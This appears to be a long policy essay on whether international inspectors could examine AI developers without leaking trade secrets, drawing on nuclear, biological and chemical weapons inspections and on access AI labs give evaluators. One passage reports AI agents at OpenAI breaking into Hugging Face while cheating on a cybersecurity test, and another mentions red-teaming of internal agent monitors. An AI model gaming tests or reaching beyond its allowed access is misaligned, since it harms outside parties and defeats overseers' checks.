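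Iran used private business as an excuse after the visit, not as a reason to prevent it. A spokesman for its atomic energy organisation said that "particles can fly anywhere" and that a private company owned the warehouse, so anything could have happened there. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank that has followed the site in satellite images, reports these remarks in *Presence of Undeclared Natural Uranium at the Turquz-Abad Nuclear Weaponization Storage Location*. Iran has to account for nuclear material on its territory whoever owns the building, so private ownership does not answer the agency's question.

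In its June 2025 *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran*, Iran described Turquzabad as an industrial area with warehouses for detergents, food, textiles and scrap. It said that a tenant had altered the ground before returning the property to its landlord and that saboteurs had probably planted the uranium. It also objected that the IAEA was relying on claims from Israel, Iran's enemy. That is a fair reason to be careful with documents and photographs from Israel, but the agency's own inspectors collected the uranium particles. The agency still does not consider Iran's explanations technically credible.

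At Turquzabad, uranium particles remained after the warehouse's contents were gone. AI inspectors could not count on similar traces. A company that rents chips in a data centre can delete its model weights and logs in an afternoon, and the next customer's work will soon overwrite what remains. Inspectors who arrived five months late might find thousands of chips running a legal job. A duty to preserve logs and storage would therefore have to begin when the inspectorate requests access, even if the host state disputes its right to inspect.

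### Cover stories that nobody exposed

We know about Kalaye Electric and Turquzabad because someone exposed them. A successful front company stays hidden, so the known cases don't show how many there have been. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat, which developed biological weapons behind a civilian pharmaceutical business, might have stayed hidden for much longer if its scientists had not defected.

The record is also missing many innocent refusals, because a company that turns inspectors away for an honest reason, and later proves to have done nothing wrong, rarely makes the news. The IAEA's reports cover Kolahdouz in a few sentences and Kalaye Electric in pages. Someone who learned about inspections only from famous cases would conclude that nearly everyone who refuses is guilty. Judging a new refusal requires knowing how often honest and dishonest parties refuse in similar circumstances, and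 neither rate can be worked out from a handful of scandals in one country.

The pattern is not uniform even within Iran. Iran refused access to a site called Marivan in 2020 and gave way after the IAEA's board censured it, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *The IAEA’s Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2023). Inspectors then found man-made uranium particles, so the site looked like another Kalaye Electric. But the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Investigations of Iran's Nuclear Activities* notes that in May 2023 the agency said it had no further questions about the site. The agency still believed that Iran had carried out explosive experiments there, which Iran describes as the disposal of old munitions. The refusal was therefore poor evidence that Iran was hiding uranium there, though it may have been better evidence of explosive experiments.

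Iran's current refusal has a different basis. In February 2026 it told the agency that normal inspections of the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States had bombed were "legally untenable and materially impracticable", according to Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). By November, inspectors had still not seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in June 2025, Cyprus Mail's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026) reports. Iran had let them into nearly all the unbombed sites at least once, so the attacks probably explain at least part of the refusal. They also give Iran a convenient reason to keep inspectors away from its most sensitive uranium.

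Iran did not plead commercial secrecy in any of these disputes, so they did not test that defence. They are better evidence against trusting an owner's account of what happens at a site. A leading AI developer is publicly known to train AI models and has valuable secrets, whereas Kalaye Electric was presented as a watch factory but made no watches. Its nearest AI equivalent would be a data centre that is on no government's list and whose owner says it only hosts websites.

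## Whether fears of leaking inspectors were justified

In the late 1990s American drug companies warned that international inspectors would expose their trade secrets. Nobody seriously accused them of making biological weapons, so their concern was probably sincere. In July 2001 the United States government repeated the warning when it rejected an agreement that would have let inspectors into their plants. The record of inspectors elsewhere gives some idea of how realistic the fear was.

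### Why drug companies objected

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides for no inspectors. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add inspections. Under the draft, states would declare every year the sites best suited to making weapons as well as medicines. A state that suspected another of cheating could ask for a challenge investigation. Inspectors would also visit declared sites without any accusation, choosing some at random and others to clear up questions about a declaration.

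The industry's lobby, PhRMA, accepted the declarations and the challenge investigations but opposed the other visits. PhRMA representatives and supporters of the visits set out their disagreement in a joint article, *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, 2000). The industry did not believe the visits were worth the risk to its proprietary information and its sites' reputations.

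Drug companies had a particular reason to worry about inspectors. A company's most valuable possession may be a strain of microbe that makes a drug in large quantities. One *E. coli* bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram and can divide every 15 minutes, according to slides for diplomats published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA, 2021). At that rate, a single stolen cell could become a billion in seven and a half hours. A strain is a little like a set of model weights in that a thief needs only one copy to make more.

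Other secrets were visible to anyone who walked through the plant. The UNODA slides list the arrangement of a production line as confidential business information. A contribution published by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, argued that chemical and biological companies have very different secrets, so the protections in the Chemical Weapons Convention were a poor guide.

The joint article proposed safeguards that both camps could support. Companies would approve the declarations about their own sites and comment on nominated inspectors, and everyone who took part in a visit would be under a confidentiality agreement. Site managers, not government officials, would decide what inspectors could see. This rule is sensible if the company is honest, but it would also let a dishonest company choose what to hide. One draft of the protocol tried to prevent this with a clause, still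 in the square brackets that mark disputed text, that barred anyone from using the right to protect commercial information to conceal a violation (BWC Ad Hoc Group, 2000).

### The American rejection

*The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) reports that by July 2001 more than 50 of the roughly 55 states in the talks had backed the chairman's compromise text as the basis for an agreement. On 25 July Donald Mahley, the head of the American delegation, said the United States could not support it even with changes.

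Mahley's main objection, in the U.S. State Department's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), was that the visits would not work. He said that thousands or even tens of thousands of American sites could matter to the convention, so visiting a small sample would neither catch nor deter a cheat. He also cited secret work on defence against biological weapons, export controls and constitutional limits.

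Mahley made two arguments about company secrets. The first was that they are everywhere in a drug plant. Its capacity reveals the size of the market and the likely profit, and its layout reveals why it is efficient. A company would have to cover up a great deal, and inspectors might still work out the rest. The second was that covering up so much would make a company look guilty, which a competitor or hostile government could exploit with false accusations.

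The second argument is better, and it would apply to an AI developer that covered half its equipment and forbade questions about its training methods. But Mahley weakened it in the same speech. The United States wanted constitutional exceptions in the protocol, and he admitted that other countries could abuse them. He was not worried, because he thought any abuse would be obvious and "the international community could draw appropriate conclusions". If observers can tell when a state is abusing an exception, they can presumably also tell when a company is using a cover honestly.

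Ten months earlier Mahley had been much more optimistic. As Rosenberg recalls in *Allergic Reaction* (2001), he told Congress that chemical inspections had shown that confidential information could be protected, and that he was confident of matching this in biology by the time a protocol was in place. Barbara Rosenberg was not neutral, since she chaired a group of scientists who wanted the protocol, but anyone could check the features of the text she points to. It allowed no sampling during visits not prompted by an accusation, which largely dealt with the danger to microbial strains, and it let the host state control access.

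Visits would also have been rare. Pearson and colleagues assumed 2,500 declared sites worldwide and calculated that inspectors would make random visits to about 3.6% of them a year. At that rate, a site would receive a random visit once every 28 years on average.

But Mahley had some reason to distrust the protections. He quoted another delegation as saying that proprietary information was "the concern of only a few advanced countries" and that the final text should not mention it.

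Rosenberg accuses American officials of encouraging the industry's criticism and using it to hide their own concerns. Her accusation is at least plausible, because the Pentagon and the CIA had secret biodefence research that inspectors might have exposed. In September 2001, The New York Times revealed that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb.

*BWC AHG Struggles For A Way Forward* (Rissanen 2001) reports that the other countries decided not to finish the protocol without the United States. It might have failed even with American support. The Acronym Institute reports that some diplomats suspected certain delegations of endorsing the text only to score "cheap points" before the expected American refusal. Rosenberg lists China, Libya, Cuba, Iran and Pakistan among the states with significant objections of their own. The drug companies' secrets were one reason for the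 collapse, but probably not the decisive one.

### What the trial visits found

Other governments had tested the industry's fear. Rosenberg counts 12 trial visits that countries other than the United States reported to the negotiators, half of which involved more than one country or foreign observers. In all 12 cases, the countries concluded that confidential information could be protected and that visits would increase confidence in compliance. The reports include the United Kingdom's *Report of a visit to a pharmaceutical research facility* (1998) and Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden's *Report of a trial random visit to a biopharmaceutical production facility* (1998).

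The United States submitted no such report. The UNODA slides describe an American trial visit meant to test ways of protecting sensitive information, but it took place at a government-owned site, so no drug company's secrets were at risk.

The trials are useful evidence that a company can answer an inspector's questions without giving away its secrets. They are much weaker evidence that it could protect those secrets from a hostile inspector, because many of the governments that ran them wanted the protocol to succeed and had little reason to send anyone who meant to steal something.

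Opinion within the industry also varied. In 2004, experts from American drug companies worked with the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, on plans for trial inspections. They disputed the claim that monitoring must compromise trade secrets (CSIS, 2004).

### Pfizer and Biopreparat

One series of visits did involve rivals. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Leningrad institute, defected to Britain and described the work of Biopreparat, the Soviet pharmaceutical organisation. Many of its institutes and factories were developing biological weapons or were ready to produce them.

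Britain and the United States protested in May 1990. Biopreparat helped write the Soviet reply, and one of its senior officials, Ken Alibek, delivered it to the foreign ministry. Slides from the Center for International and Security Studies at Maryland (CISSM, 2013) quote the deputy minister who received it as telling Alibek that "none of what is written here is true". Alibek later called the whole reply a lie.

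American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, but their hosts kept them out of key areas. They got their most useful information from a technician at a Siberian institute. David Kelly, a British inspector, later recounted that the technician told him the staff worked with smallpox virus, which the managers then denied. AI companies worry most about an employee saying too much to a visitor, but inspectors may also learn from such conversations what a tour is designed to hide.

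In September 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to allow visits to any non-military biological site at any time. Inspectors could take samples, interview staff and make video recordings, but had to respect proprietary information. The Americans and British visited four more Russian sites in 1993 and 1994 and again could not enter suspicious areas.

Russian inspectors in turn visited Pfizer plants in the United States, including one in Indiana in February 1994. The US Army had built the Indiana plant during the Second World War to make anthrax bombs but never made any there, and Pfizer later used it to make antibiotics.

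The visit did lasting damage to the industry's willingness to accept inspectors, partly because the State Department handled it badly. Pfizer had to receive inspectors from a recent enemy because of a dispute between governments, and gained nothing in return. As far as is publicly known, the Russians took no trade secrets. By 1996 the three governments had abandoned the arrangement.

Russia used its right to inspect an innocent American company while keeping its own suspicious buildings closed. An AI treaty could produce the same result if it let each side decide how far to open its own sites. The remedy is to make each visit conditional on equal access for the other side, and to suspend visits when one side stops complying.

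Biopreparat is also a reason not to exempt commercial sites. Equipment that grows microbes for antibiotics can also grow anthrax, and a drug factory has a legitimate reason to buy it. Rosenberg cites Douglas MacEachin, a former CIA deputy director for intelligence, who thought that a government seeking biological weapons would ideally hide the work in a commercial plant. He argued that if inspectors could visit the plant, the government would have to move the work to a secret site, at greater cost and risk.

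### Spies in the Iraq inspections

Inspections in Iraq produced the clearest proof that an intelligence service can exploit an inspectorate. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Iraq worked hard to hide them, and UNSCOM began listening to the radio traffic of the security units that were hiding them. According to Time, Israel's intelligence service supplied the scanners, which inspectors carried in backpacks.

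UNSCOM knew about this eavesdropping operation, at least at first. Its former head, Rolf Ekeus, said the UN controlled it. Scott Ritter, who led the work against Iraqi concealment, said his team discarded anything it learned about Saddam Hussein's personal safety. But he said the United States took over the eavesdropping in March 1998, according to a newspaper report reposted by the Global Policy Forum. Washington then gave UNSCOM the material relevant to weapons and kept the rest. American officials blamed Iraq for using the same institutions to guard both its weapons and its leaders, the Arms Control Association reported.

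The United States ran another operation without telling UNSCOM. Gellman (1999), a Washington Post reporter, revealed that American intelligence had placed agents and equipment in UN teams for three years. The technicians who installed and operated UNSCOM's monitoring equipment hid antennas in it to intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their units, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* (1999). The messages were unrelated to banned weapons.

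An American official told CBS News that no intelligence "gathered to support UNSCOM" had served efforts to overthrow the Iraqi government. This denial did not cover the microwave messages, which were not gathered to support UNSCOM.

Vest and Madsen (1999) claim that France and Russia, which had business interests in Iraq, also used inspectors as spies. If true, this would be the closest thing to commercial espionage in the Iraq case.

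Iraq had long complained that the inspectors were spying on it, and it was partly right, but it was also hiding weapons work. Until 1995 it denied having had an offensive biological weapons programme, which turned out to be extensive.

UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and never went back. A year later the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a body that employed its inspectors as UN staff instead of borrowing them from governments. An AI inspectorate could copy that rule, but the rule would not have been enough in Iraq, where the spying depended on equipment that UNSCOM had good reason to install. A state hosting AI inspectors would also need to open and test their equipment and keep identical copies for comparison.

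### What Iran has shown and what it has only claimed

Iran's recent accusations against the IAEA mix fact and assertion. In June 2025, shortly before Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, Iranian media published documents that Iran said it had taken from Israel. The media claimed the documents proved "full cooperation" between Israel and the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, according to Iran International's *Iranian media says alleged document trove points to Israel-IAEA collusion* (2025). Sources quoted by the Iranian news agency Fars also said the IAEA had secretly passed Iran's confidential communications to Israel.

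The documents Iran published do not appear to prove that the IAEA colluded with Israel. According to Ynet's *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion*, one appears to be a plan for an academic panel that included a former Israeli envoy to the agency. Israel Hayom's *Iranian media claims first leak from documents allegedly stolen from Israel* (2025) also found no concrete evidence of collusion. Both outlets are Israeli and hardly impartial, but Iran had every reason to publish its best evidence first.

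Iran probably obtained some real Israeli material. Grossi said that the information Iran claimed to have seized seemed to refer to Israel's Soreq nuclear research centre, according to Ynet's *IAEA confirms Iran’s alleged data theft tied to Israeli nuclear research center*. Iran's intelligence minister later said that the files included photographs and personal details of Grossi and his family, and that Israel had spied on the agency (Channel8's *Tehran Publishes Leaked Data, Claims Israel Monitored UN Nuclear Watchdog*). This fits poorly with the first accusation, since Israel would have had less need to spy on Grossi if he had been cooperating fully.

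In July 2025 an Iranian member of parliament, Mahmoud Nabavian, said that Iran had found "spy chips" in inspectors' shoes. He also repeated the charge that Grossi had given Iran's reports to Israel. The Saudi newspaper Okaz reported his remarks. He gave no public evidence for either claim.

Iran has complained, correctly, that confidential IAEA reports reach journalists before the agency releases them. *Iran Vows Legal Action over IAEA Confidential Report Leak*, in Asharq Al-Awsat, describes one such protest by an Iranian ambassador. It happened again on 13 November 2026, when the Associated Press described a report that the agency had sent to member states that day, including the size of Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60%. But the agency's inspectors may not have been involved, since any member state's delegation can pass on a report once it has been sent to them.

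That report also described a letter in which Iran objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran wanted assurances that nobody would disclose or exploit what the agency learned. The worry is reasonable, because so much money could tempt an inspector as well as an Iranian official. Iran's main argument, however, was that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear sites.

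In May 2025 the IAEA told its members that it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed highly sensitive agency documents, according to Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust*. If so, Iran could have learned what the inspectors knew and what they might ask next. An AI inspectorate would have to protect its plans from the states it inspects as carefully as it protects those states' secrets from each other.

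### The chemical weapons inspectorate

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, has had security problems too. In April 2018 Dutch intelligence officers caught four Russian agents beside its headquarters in The Hague with a car carrying equipment for breaking into the OPCW's wifi. The Russian government denied any wrongdoing.

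Russian agents were also spying on the Spiez laboratory in Switzerland, which had analysed samples from the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in England. Al-Bab's *Denying the Obvious* recounts that Russia obtained the laboratory's confidential report and that its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, quoted from it in public. The Russians seem to have been interested in investigations that embarrassed their government or its allies. But anyone who broke into the OPCW's network might still have found a way to its files on chemical companies.

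The best-known leak from inside an inspectorate came from two former inspectors who disagreed with the OPCW's investigation of a 2018 chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma. Internal documents about the investigation became public, and an inquiry concluded that both inspectors had committed "deliberate and premeditated breaches of confidentiality", according to Diplomat Magazine's *OPCW's Director-General Shares Report Findings with States Parties*. The leak was part of a political argument about who was responsible for the attack and involved no company's secrets.

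### How often inspectors have leaked company secrets

No international inspector was proven to have passed a company's trade secret to a competitor in any of these episodes. The closest cases are the claim about French and Russian inspectors in Iraq, and the Pfizer visit, after which no theft came to light. The most damaging known theft of nuclear trade secrets was by an employee, Abdul Qadeer Khan, who copied centrifuge designs in the 1970s while working for a Dutch contractor and took them to Pakistan.

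Intelligence leaks are better documented than leaks of trade secrets. The United States used the Iraq inspections to gather intelligence, Russia tried to break into the OPCW and used a confidential laboratory report, and the IAEA says that Iran obtained IAEA documents.

The absence of known commercial cases does not show that the leak rate is zero, because some leaks may never have become known. Chemical inspectors have made roughly 4,000 visits to commercial plants. If only one leak in ten becomes known, 30 leaks would produce three known cases on average, with about a 5% chance of none. The record is therefore compatible with a few dozen leaks at most, or fewer than one per hundred visits. If companies notice only one leak in a hundred, the record is much weaker evidence that leaks are rare.

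A more serious reason for caution is that AI trade secrets can have military value. A government has little use for the layout of an antibiotics factory, so a spy on a chemical inspection team would not usually bother with it. But an efficient way of training AI models is valuable to both a company and its government's military. An intelligence service might steal such a secret for its own use and later pass it to a domestic developer. American officials already accuse China of taking AI know-how for national purposes, and China could make similar complaints about American spying. The good record on commercial secrets is therefore less reassuring for AI, and the Iraq operation is probably a better guide to the risk.

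### What binds inspectors, and who pays when they leak

Treaties rely mainly on controls on people and documents to prevent leaks. OPCW inspectors sign secrecy agreements that continue for five years after they leave the organisation. Many AI secrets would lose their value within that time, though perhaps not a new architecture. The OPCW also classifies sensitive information at three levels and limits access to staff who need it. The IAEA's members have approved similar rules for its staff.

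States can also reject individual inspectors. This allows a government to exclude someone it suspects of spying without having to prove it, but also to exclude an inspector for being too effective. In September 2023 Iran barred several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors, about a third of the core group working there. An AI treaty could allow a limited number of rejections each year without a reason, and require a reason for any beyond that.

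If a leak happens anyway, the OPCW's 20-member Confidentiality Commission can hear disputes over the breach between a member state and the organisation. It also hears cases that the conference of member states refers to it or that two states agree to bring (OPCW). The commission practises every year. In 2016 it rehearsed disputes between two states and between a state and the organisation's staff (OPCW, 2016), and in 2018 an official declared it ready to act "if called upon" (OPCW, 2018). The OPCW's *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2024) describes plans for mock cases in conciliation and arbitration that year.

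These announcements mention no real dispute, possibly because chemical inspectors rarely leak secrets. Another possible reason is that a government would have to describe the lost secret to make its case, and few companies want 20 more people to learn it.

A company that suffered a leak would have trouble getting compensation from the inspectorate. It cannot take its own case to the commission, so its government has to be willing to do so. Under the convention, the OPCW is not liable for breaches by its staff, who also have immunity from national courts. The head of the organisation can waive that immunity in serious cases but does not have to. After the Douma leaks, the inquiry identified remedies that included more training and a review of internal rules. American law partly makes up for the difficulty of getting compensation by letting companies sue their own government, but companies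 elsewhere may not have that right.

An AI treaty could offer companies more than the OPCW does. Member states could pay into a compensation fund in proportion to the size of their AI industries, and companies could claim from it directly. A company would describe the lost secret to a small panel in a closed session, and the panel could check sealed records that the company had deposited before the inspection. If a rival later released a model using the same idea, the records would show that the company had it first, but not that an inspector had leaked it. The inspectorate would hold the visit logs and know which inspectors saw what, so it should have to disprove a plausible claim, much as the government must under the American law.

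## What AI companies and their governments already let outsiders see

The access a company already gives outsiders is one way to judge its fear of leaks. AI developers show unreleased models, internal documents and training data to contractors, government testers, nonprofit researchers and even the lawyers of people suing them. A developer may have good reason to show a log to one outsider and not another, but it should be able to explain why.

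### Hosts and contractors

Anthropic does much of its computing on chips and in data centres supplied by Google and Amazon, which both sell their own AI models. Whoever runs a data centre can see how many chips a customer uses, when the chips are busy and how much power they draw. Inspectors would need much the same information to enforce a limit on training runs. Contracts and encryption restrict what the host can learn about the model.

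OpenAI gave much more to Microsoft, its longtime investor and cloud host. Under terms the two companies published in October 2025, Microsoft may use OpenAI's models, including their architecture and weights, until 2032. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods end sooner. Microsoft builds competing models, so a rival holds some of OpenAI's most valuable secrets under contract. But Microsoft paid billions of dollars for them, which no inspectorate would do.

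Contractors see other parts of the work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links AI incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to tests misconfigured by one firm, Irregular, so three competitors were relying on the same contractor. Developers do react when a contractor gets too close to a rival. After Meta bought almost half of Scale AI, which prepared training data for several developers, in June 2025, OpenAI wound down its work with Scale and Google reportedly planned to do the same. Their willingness to lose a supplier suggests that they took the risk of leaks to a rival seriously.

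### Government testers

Companies also let governments test models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to this with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have since done the same, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The UK's AI Security Institute has similar arrangements. In September 2025 Anthropic said it had given both bodies versions of its models without safeguards, prototypes of new safeguards, and documents about known weaknesses.

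Neither institute can compel a company to take part, but American developers let the British one, which belongs to a foreign government, test unreleased models. The European Commission has also held talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about access. In August 2025 those two rivals announced that each had run its safety tests on the other's models, with some safeguards relaxed (PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*). The tests covered only public models.

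### METR and the Hugging Face investigation

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. METR reported that, for a review in 2025, Anthropic shared unredacted internal documents, answered questions in writing and let it interview key employees. A METR staff member later spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

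According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models in early 2026. The access included the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI later accused people linked to Moonshot of trying to extract the same kind of text. Four competitors therefore trusted the same small organisation with their unreleased models, which put METR in a position close to the one an inspectorate would be in.

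In July 2026 AI agents inside OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI let two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigate. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they were on site for only six days. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output Greenblatt said was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. If a treaty promised access without setting its length, a host state could restrict inspectors in the same way without citing trade secrets.

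### The promise of embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring outside evaluators into the company. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) reported that they would get desks and badges, see Anthropic's training and safety procedures, and could publish key findings without its editorial control. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised evaluators "employee-like access".

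Later that month Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord that encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) points out that nobody had settled who would pay the evaluators or how much they would see.

Anthropic first named Accenture as an embedded evaluator, and will pay for the work itself. Accenture is a consultancy with which Anthropic already ran a joint business group. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had also admitted six METR employees.

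OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares three of the arrangements. Its sources are Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and two UA.News articles that relay TechCrunch's reporting, *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* and *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

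| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | No end date announced | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Material | Internal tools and systems, much as Anthropic's own risk teams have | Code, datasets, training records and partly trained models, for agreed questions only | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected safety tests and documents |
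| Employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Only staff whom OpenAI has authorised | Only researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
| What the company can keep out of the report | Customer data, legally privileged information, some architecture details | Confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions | Intellectual property, other non-public information, all results on internal-only models |

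OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo to protect intellectual property, but not because the material is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal chat, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. In October it had dismissed three safety researchers. Two said they were dismissed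 because of their dealings with outside evaluators, while OpenAI said all three had broken its rules on sensitive information.

Anthropic and OpenAI sell similar products and have similar secrets, so commercial secrecy alone probably does not explain OpenAI's tighter limits. OpenAI may be more cautious, or may want to try short pilots before granting more. But a company that refused inspectors access to its staff would have to explain why a competitor could allow it. Judge Bernal used similar reasoning against xAI when he noted that other developers had published summaries of their training data.

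### What Anthropic let METR see but not publish

METR had also spent 11 weeks studying how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. It reported on 5 November that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. This work began before the October agreement, and its looser terms let Anthropic remove any non-public information from the report. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

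Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the company's cuts in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and publishing them would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. METR could say that Anthropic had made cuts and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

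Some of the evidence hidden from the public mattered. In August Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a consultant's commentary (Brinsa, 2026), recounts that Anthropic expressed less certainty in its private report. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

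Anthropic let METR see its secrets but limited what METR could publish. International inspectors could work the same way, reading the evidence on site and sending governments only their findings. Rival governments would then have to trust the inspectors without seeing their evidence. That would be hard for Washington and Beijing, but easier than trusting each other without inspectors.

### Training data in the copyright suits

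Opposing lawyers have more reason than a nonprofit to use what they find against a company. In September 2024, authors suing OpenAI for copyright infringement agreed with the company on how their side could inspect its training data. Reviewers would work at OpenAI's San Francisco office, on a secured computer with no internet connection. They had to show identification, sign a visitor log and accept a confidentiality agreement. They could not bring phones, cameras or their own computers into the room. They could take notes, under restrictions, but could not copy any of the data.

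The New York Times and the Daily News, which had brought separate suits, searched the data on virtual machines (simulated computers) that OpenAI provided. The newspapers' lawyers said that on 14 November 2024 OpenAI engineers erased the programs and search results stored on one of them. The company recovered most of the data, but without the folder structure and file names, so the newspapers could not use it to determine where OpenAI had used their articles. They had spent more than 150 hours searching since the start of the month. Their lawyers said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate. OpenAI blamed a configuration change that the newspapers had requested and denied that any files were lost.

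AI inspectors working on a company's machine could lose their results in the same way. To guard against this, they could seal a copy of their work each evening, keep it in the building, and require both sides to approve any change to the machine.

OpenAI also tried to withhold customer data in these suits, citing its users' privacy. In January 2026 a federal judge upheld an order to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed.

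The court cases are good evidence that a developer can show its training data to an adversary without letting it leave the building. They are weaker evidence that it could safely show the data to a foreign state. Lawyers who break a confidentiality order risk their careers and can be punished by the judge, while treaty inspectors may have immunity.

### Models that anyone can download

A developer that publishes its weights cannot claim they are secret. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026 and promised to publish the full weights within days. A month earlier, Z.AI had released GLM-5.2, which an American government evaluator called "probably the most capable open-weight AI model". Alibaba's Qwen models have more than a billion downloads, according to the National Law Review.

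Inspectors can test a model with published weights for dangerous abilities on their own computers. The architecture is largely public too, because nobody can run the weights without knowing how the model's parts fit together. But the training data, the training methods and the records of computing use can all remain secret, and the developer may have newer models that it has not released. China's leading developers therefore have less to protect than their American competitors when inspectors test a published model, but about as much when inspectors examine a training run.

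### Who controls the release of a model

The American government has decided who can use its companies' models. That makes it hard to believe governments if they say that admitting inspectors is up to the company.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary system in which developers give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before other partners get them. Officials use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models the system covers. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that officials may help choose the partners who get early access, and that the order gives no criteria for the choice.

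Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic in an unpublished letter that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the models it had released days earlier. A second letter exempted some trusted partners, and Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards. In the same weeks OpenAI at first limited its GPT-5.6 models to organisations the government had vetted. OpenAI said this should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE (2026).

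The administration completed the voluntary system's detailed rules in August but did not publish them. In October critics were calling the result a de facto licensing system, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls it "voluntary" in name only. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a milder description, "pre-release cooperation mechanism". *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that it is unclear whether the rules bar companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If they do, a company that wanted to admit foreign inspectors might need the US government's permission.

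An article in Just Security argues that the June order could not have made licensing compulsory without authority from Congress. But export control law does give the government power over foreign access, including access by inspectors from abroad. A January 2025 rule requires licences to export the weights of advanced closed models. It had not been repealed by July 2026, although the Commerce Department had stopped enforcing it.

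China's government has formal powers to inspect AI companies at home. Under its 2023 rules on generative AI services, providers must explain the sources, scale and types of their training data and how their algorithms work if regulators ask. Officials must keep confidential any trade secrets they learn. In 2024 the Financial Times reported that internet regulators were testing companies' models for political content, and quoted an employee who said a team had worked in his company's conference room. Beijing could therefore hardly argue that Chinese companies never give officials this kind of access.

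### Your own government and your rival's

A company can reply that showing a secret to its own government is less risky than showing it to a rival's. An American official who leaks a training method to a competitor can go to prison, and the US government gains nothing from weakening its own industry, whereas a Chinese inspector might be promoted for passing the method to a Chinese developer. China has reason enough to worry about American inspectors too, because the United States used the Iraq inspections to spy.

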